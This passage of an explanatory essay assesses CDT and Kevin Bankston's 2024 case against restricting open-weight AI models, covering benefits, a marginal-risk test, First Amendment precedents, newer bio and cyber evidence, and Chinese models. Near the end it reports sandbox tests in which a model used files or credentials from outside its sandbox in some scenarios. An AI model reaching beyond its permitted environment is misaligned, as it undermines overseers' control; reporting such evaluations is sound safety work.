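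The company went further in 2026. Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, describes a broader programme that has AI "at its core" and covers safety and security as well as privacy. The system fills in documents and scans proposals and code for problems during development. In most cases AI does the first review, while experts check its accuracy and focus on new and serious cases. Manual work is to be "the fallback — not the default". Protti says the system finds risks earlier and produces much better outcomes, but gives no error rates and does not say how often experts overrule it.

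Those figures would be useful because Meta has misjudged its AI elsewhere. In August, Stan (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* that the company had explored cutting some teams by up to 60%, then cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents did not deliver what it had hoped. The report was about staffing in general and is not evidence that the risk reviews were failing.

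Bankston was probably right that he needed Sherman to get anything done. But a backer's support ends when he loses influence or his priorities change, and the protections that have held up best at Meta are those an outside authority can enforce. A 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, which came with a $5 billion fine, required Meta to create its present risk organisation. The terms bind the company until 2039, according to CPO Magazine, so it can automate its privacy reviews but cannot stop doing them. No known order required it to keep a Responsible AI team. The ad system followed the same pattern, working much better for housing ads than for the kinds Meta had added voluntarily.

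## What does Bankston argue about open models, and does the argument hold?

Bankston argues that open-weight models bring large benefits, and that the government should not restrict them until there is good evidence that they add significant risk beyond what closed models and the internet already make possible. As of late 2026, this is still a good argument against a ban. But the evidence of danger is stronger than when he made it, especially for hacking, and waiting for evidence is risky because nobody can take back a released model.

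Bankston made the argument in three places in 2024. The longest is the 40-page comment that CDT (2024) sent to the NTIA on 27 March. It sets out CDT's position, but it lists Bankston as the contact, and the notes for the podcast The Road to Accountable AI credit him as its author. The second is a paper with 25 authors, including Bankston, Bogen and people from Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models. The third is his interview on the podcast, the only one of the three in which he speaks for himself.

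### The benefits

CDT claims three main benefits: open models spread power, speed up innovation and let outsiders examine how AI works.

A company that builds on a closed model depends on a developer who can change the model or the terms at any time. Companies told CDT that such changes made it hard to keep their products stable. With an open model, they can keep the version they have and move it to another host. CDT admits that openness doesn't always weaken big firms. Google's open source Android made Google more powerful, though it also gave many phone makers a way to compete with Apple.

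CDT's examples of innovation include Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that researchers fine-tuned for less than $600. In early tests, it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Small open models can also run on a laptop, so private data can stay on the device.

The best-supported benefit of open models is that outsiders can examine them. Researchers testing for bias found that GPT-4 was more likely to suggest a death sentence when a defendant's statement was in African American English. But they could not run all their tests on GPT-4. One test needed the probability the model gave to every possible next word, and OpenAI's interface showed only the top five. Anyone who has a model's weights can calculate all of these probabilities.

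Another of CDT's examples, the discovery of child abuse images in the LAION training data set, shows the value of open data rather than open weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which Bankston co-wrote, is more careful about this. It points out that tracing how a bias gets from the data into a model requires the data, which most open developers do not publish. It also calls the economic benefits "largely undocumented". So the benefits are real, but nobody has a good estimate of their size.

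### The marginal risk test

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing marginal risk, the risk an open model adds, and apply them to two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Faking intimate images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target people they know or public figures |
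| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers have long had free tools for this | People used Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| 3. Describe existing defences | Defenders run the same tools, use several layers of protection and pay for bug reports | Platforms can remove images, but the software is already widespread |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Open models can be fine-tuned on one person and used by non-experts; there are real victims |
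| 5. Ask how easily defences could adapt | Defenders can use AI too, and have better access to their own systems | Models run on a phone or laptop, so the better targets are custom models and the sites that spread images |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep access to the best tools, and better models do not upset the balance | People will go on misusing models that are already out |
| Result in 2024 | Low | Considerable |

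The answers differ mainly because of steps 4 and 5. Fake intimate images had already hurt people, and there was no good way to stop someone from making them at home.

CDT was less direct about such images. It called them a serious harm, but suggested that large open models might add little to the harm from smaller, specialised open models already in circulation. This argument compares open models with other open models, so it cannot show whether releasing weights does harm.

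The choice of comparison is a general weakness of the test. If each new model is compared only with the last release, every release can look nearly harmless while the total risk keeps growing. Kapoor and colleagues allow several comparisons and ask researchers to state their assumptions, which helps, but they do not say which comparison should decide a release. They also say their test does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. In a footnote, they set aside the possibility of AI taking over.

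They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be right.

CDT itself makes two important concessions. The first is that nobody can recall an open model or reliably fix every copy, whereas Microsoft could change its image generator's filters after people used it to make fake sexual pictures of Taylor Swift. CDT replies that safeguards have proved fragile in both open and closed models, but that difference remains.

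CDT's second concession is that the security record of open source software may not carry over to AI. Open source programmers say that with enough people looking, someone will find every bug. This works for ordinary software because most users want the repair. In an AI model, the "bug" may be that it will help with a cyberattack, and an attacker has good reason to keep the unrepaired version.

### The First Amendment

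CDT also argues that some restrictions would be unconstitutional. Its main precedents concern 1990s US rules that required a licence to export encryption software and counted posting it online as an export. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that source code is expression, because cryptographers use it to share ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court treated the licence requirement as a prior restraint, a rule that blocks publication in advance. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is speech but applied a less strict test, because the rule targeted what the code does. The government still had to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural".

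These precedents are weaker than they look. The court that decided *Bernstein* withdrew its opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, which CDT mentions only in a footnote. The *Junger* court sent the case back to the lower court because the government had changed the export rule in the meantime, and it did not strike the rule down.

It is also unclear whether weights are like source code. The courts thought it important that programmers can read code, but nobody can read weights. CDT raises this problem itself and answers that weights may be even more expressive than encryption code, since they reflect a vast amount of human language and people can use them to produce text and images. A third case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), partly supports the argument, because the court treated even code meant for machines as speech. But the court upheld an order against posting a program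 that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A court could easily apply the same reasoning to a model that helps people break into computers.

If weights count as speech, a rule requiring developers to get a licence before release is the hardest to defend. It stops publication before the model has done any harm, and US courts presume such rules unconstitutional. CDT says that a licensing system would need at least clear criteria, time limits and quick access to a court. Disclosure rules and required risk assessments are easier to justify, particularly when they concern plain facts about a model. Rules for specific uses, such as choosing tenants, raise the fewest problems and are the kind Bankston prefers.

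Later rulings are mixed, and none was about publishing model weights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media companies are engaged in expression when they curate their feeds, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether this would apply to choices a company leaves to AI. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US, and gave considerable weight to the government's predictions about national security. That makes judges less likely to strike down a rule on open models on the ground that the danger is only predicted. The same year, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

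The licensing question has become practical. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed letting the government block advanced models that fail independent safety tests, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). By CDT's reasoning, applying this to open weights would be a prior restraint, though with clearer criteria than the old encryption rules had.

In an interview on The Road to Accountable AI, Bankston asked listeners to treat anything he said about the First Amendment as his own view, not CDT's. He used the encryption fight mostly to make the practical argument that software is only bits, so a government that tries to stop it from crossing borders will probably fail.

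### The opposing case and NTIA's advice

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made the opposing case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They agreed that open release had done a lot of good, but thought that some models built in the near future might be too dangerous to publish, because anyone could remove the safeguards and nobody could undo the release. They proposed getting many of the same benefits in other ways, such as giving researchers controlled access or releasing a model in stages.

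Both sides accept that release is irreversible, but they disagree about who has the burden of proof. CDT puts it on the government, because the government would be restricting speech and research. Seger and colleagues want developers to assess the danger before release, because evidence that arrives afterward may come too late.

Testing closed models can partly solve this problem. They usually reach a new ability first, so the tests can show what open models will soon be able to do. Waiting for evidence is reasonable as long as someone runs those tests and can act on the results in time.

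That is close to what NTIA recommended in July 2024. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions and advised the government to keep monitoring the models, an approach Bankston compared to a doctor's "watchful waiting". He also said that NTIA's report cited CDT's comment more than any other, and the paper he co-wrote even more often. The report therefore shows that his side was persuasive, but it doesn't independently confirm that his side was right.

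### The evidence since 2024

CDT based its argument about biological weapons on two experiments in which teams planned an imaginary attack, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. RAND found that the model made no statistically significant difference. OpenAI found slight improvements with GPT-4, but they weren't significant either. CDT concluded that models mostly repeat what is already online, and that the main obstacles are getting the materials and doing the work.

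A later experiment supports that view. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a laboratory. Those with help from AI did not complete significantly more of the core tasks than those without it. Laboratory results are stronger evidence than a written plan, but the study covered only novices and models from mid-2025.

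Developers have become more worried about their newer models. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which covers weapons that already exist. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers new kinds of weapons. These are a company's judgements about its own closed models, and they don't show that anyone has used one to build a weapon. But CDT's statement that nobody had clearly demonstrated an added risk is less reassuring when a developer thinks its model calls for extra precautions.

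The change is clearer in hacking. In 2024 CDT could cite a finding by Microsoft and OpenAI that attackers used their models mainly as "another productivity tool". In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* says the model found hundreds of flaws in Firefox, and others that had gone unnoticed for decades in widely used software. The institute, which opposes restrictions on open models, argues that limiting access to one company's model does not keep the ability itself under control.

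The UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). If that gap also applied to Mythos, an open model with similar abilities would have been due by about November. According to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the risks could become significant at exactly that level of ability.

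So the "low" result in the table is out of date, or at least needs checking again. It depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and on stronger models not upsetting the balance between attackers and defenders. The gap of a few months helps defenders, who can use a closed model to find and repair flaws before attackers get a comparable open one. But that advantage comes from keeping the strongest models closed for a while, and it does not help a hospital or small business that takes a year to install updates.

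Anthropic raised a related objection in July 2026, doubting that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. It gave the example of biology, where someone might turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it sells closed models, but the difference in speed is real. CDT had argued that better biotechnology would eventually favour defence. Even if that is true, it does not help much during the years before the defences are ready.

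CDT wrote in 2024 that the fear of losing control of AI should not be dismissed, but that it came mostly from philosophers and had little factual support. That description no longer fits. When Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computer environment), Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, and Anthropic rated the risk of dangerous behaviour from that model as low. These results are far from an AI escaping and causing a disaster, but they do show why being able to replace a model matters.

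### Chinese models

Some parts of Bankston's argument about China have held up better than others. On The Road to Accountable AI, he said that restricting American open models would not stop China, which could build its own or get them from other countries. He argued that restrictions would only slow American developers and leave the world market to Chinese ones. He also expected government censorship to make Chinese models less useful.

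He was right that China would have strong models whatever the US did with its own weights. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard within a day of its launch in July 2026, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). It was also much cheaper than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. But Kimi K3's success is hard to reconcile with his expectation that Chinese models would be at a disadvantage. Censorship hardly matters to programmers, though it may matter to people asking about politics.

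How much of this Moonshot did alone is disputed. Lawfare quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accusing Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which means training its model on the answers of American models. If he is right, China did rely on American technology. But a company can distill a closed model through its normal service, so keeping the weights secret would not have prevented this.

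Kimi K3 also makes the marginal risk test harder to use. Once a powerful Chinese model is available to everyone, an American model of similar strength adds little risk. That is a good reason not to single out American developers, but it does not make the Chinese model safer.

### Testing instead of a ban

Few people in the US debate now want to ban open weights outright. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that 235 companies signed a July letter defending open weights, which Microsoft organised. The signatories (Microsoft, 2026) repeat much of CDT's case about competition and control but put more stress on American leadership. Anthropic also opposes a ban, but wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

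Researchers from the two sides of the 2024 debate have also moved closer. Seger and several of Bankston's former co-authors worked together on *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a paper about the unsolved safety problems of open models.

Testing is fairly consistent with CDT's argument, since CDT called for better tests and for a way to notice when an open model crosses a dangerous threshold. The legal difficulty arises if developers are barred from publishing a model that fails. A rule that only requires them to test a model and report the results would be easier to defend in court, but it would not stop a company determined to release the model anyway.

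The government may not be collecting that information. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open-weight models. If so, the US has followed NTIA's advice not to restrict these models but has not done the monitoring that was supposed to make this safe.

Neither Bankston nor CDT is known to have publicly revised his argument in response to the newer evidence. He left room to do so in 2024, when he said that he and his co-authors were not ruling out restrictions and were arguing only that the models then available, or coming soon, did not justify them.
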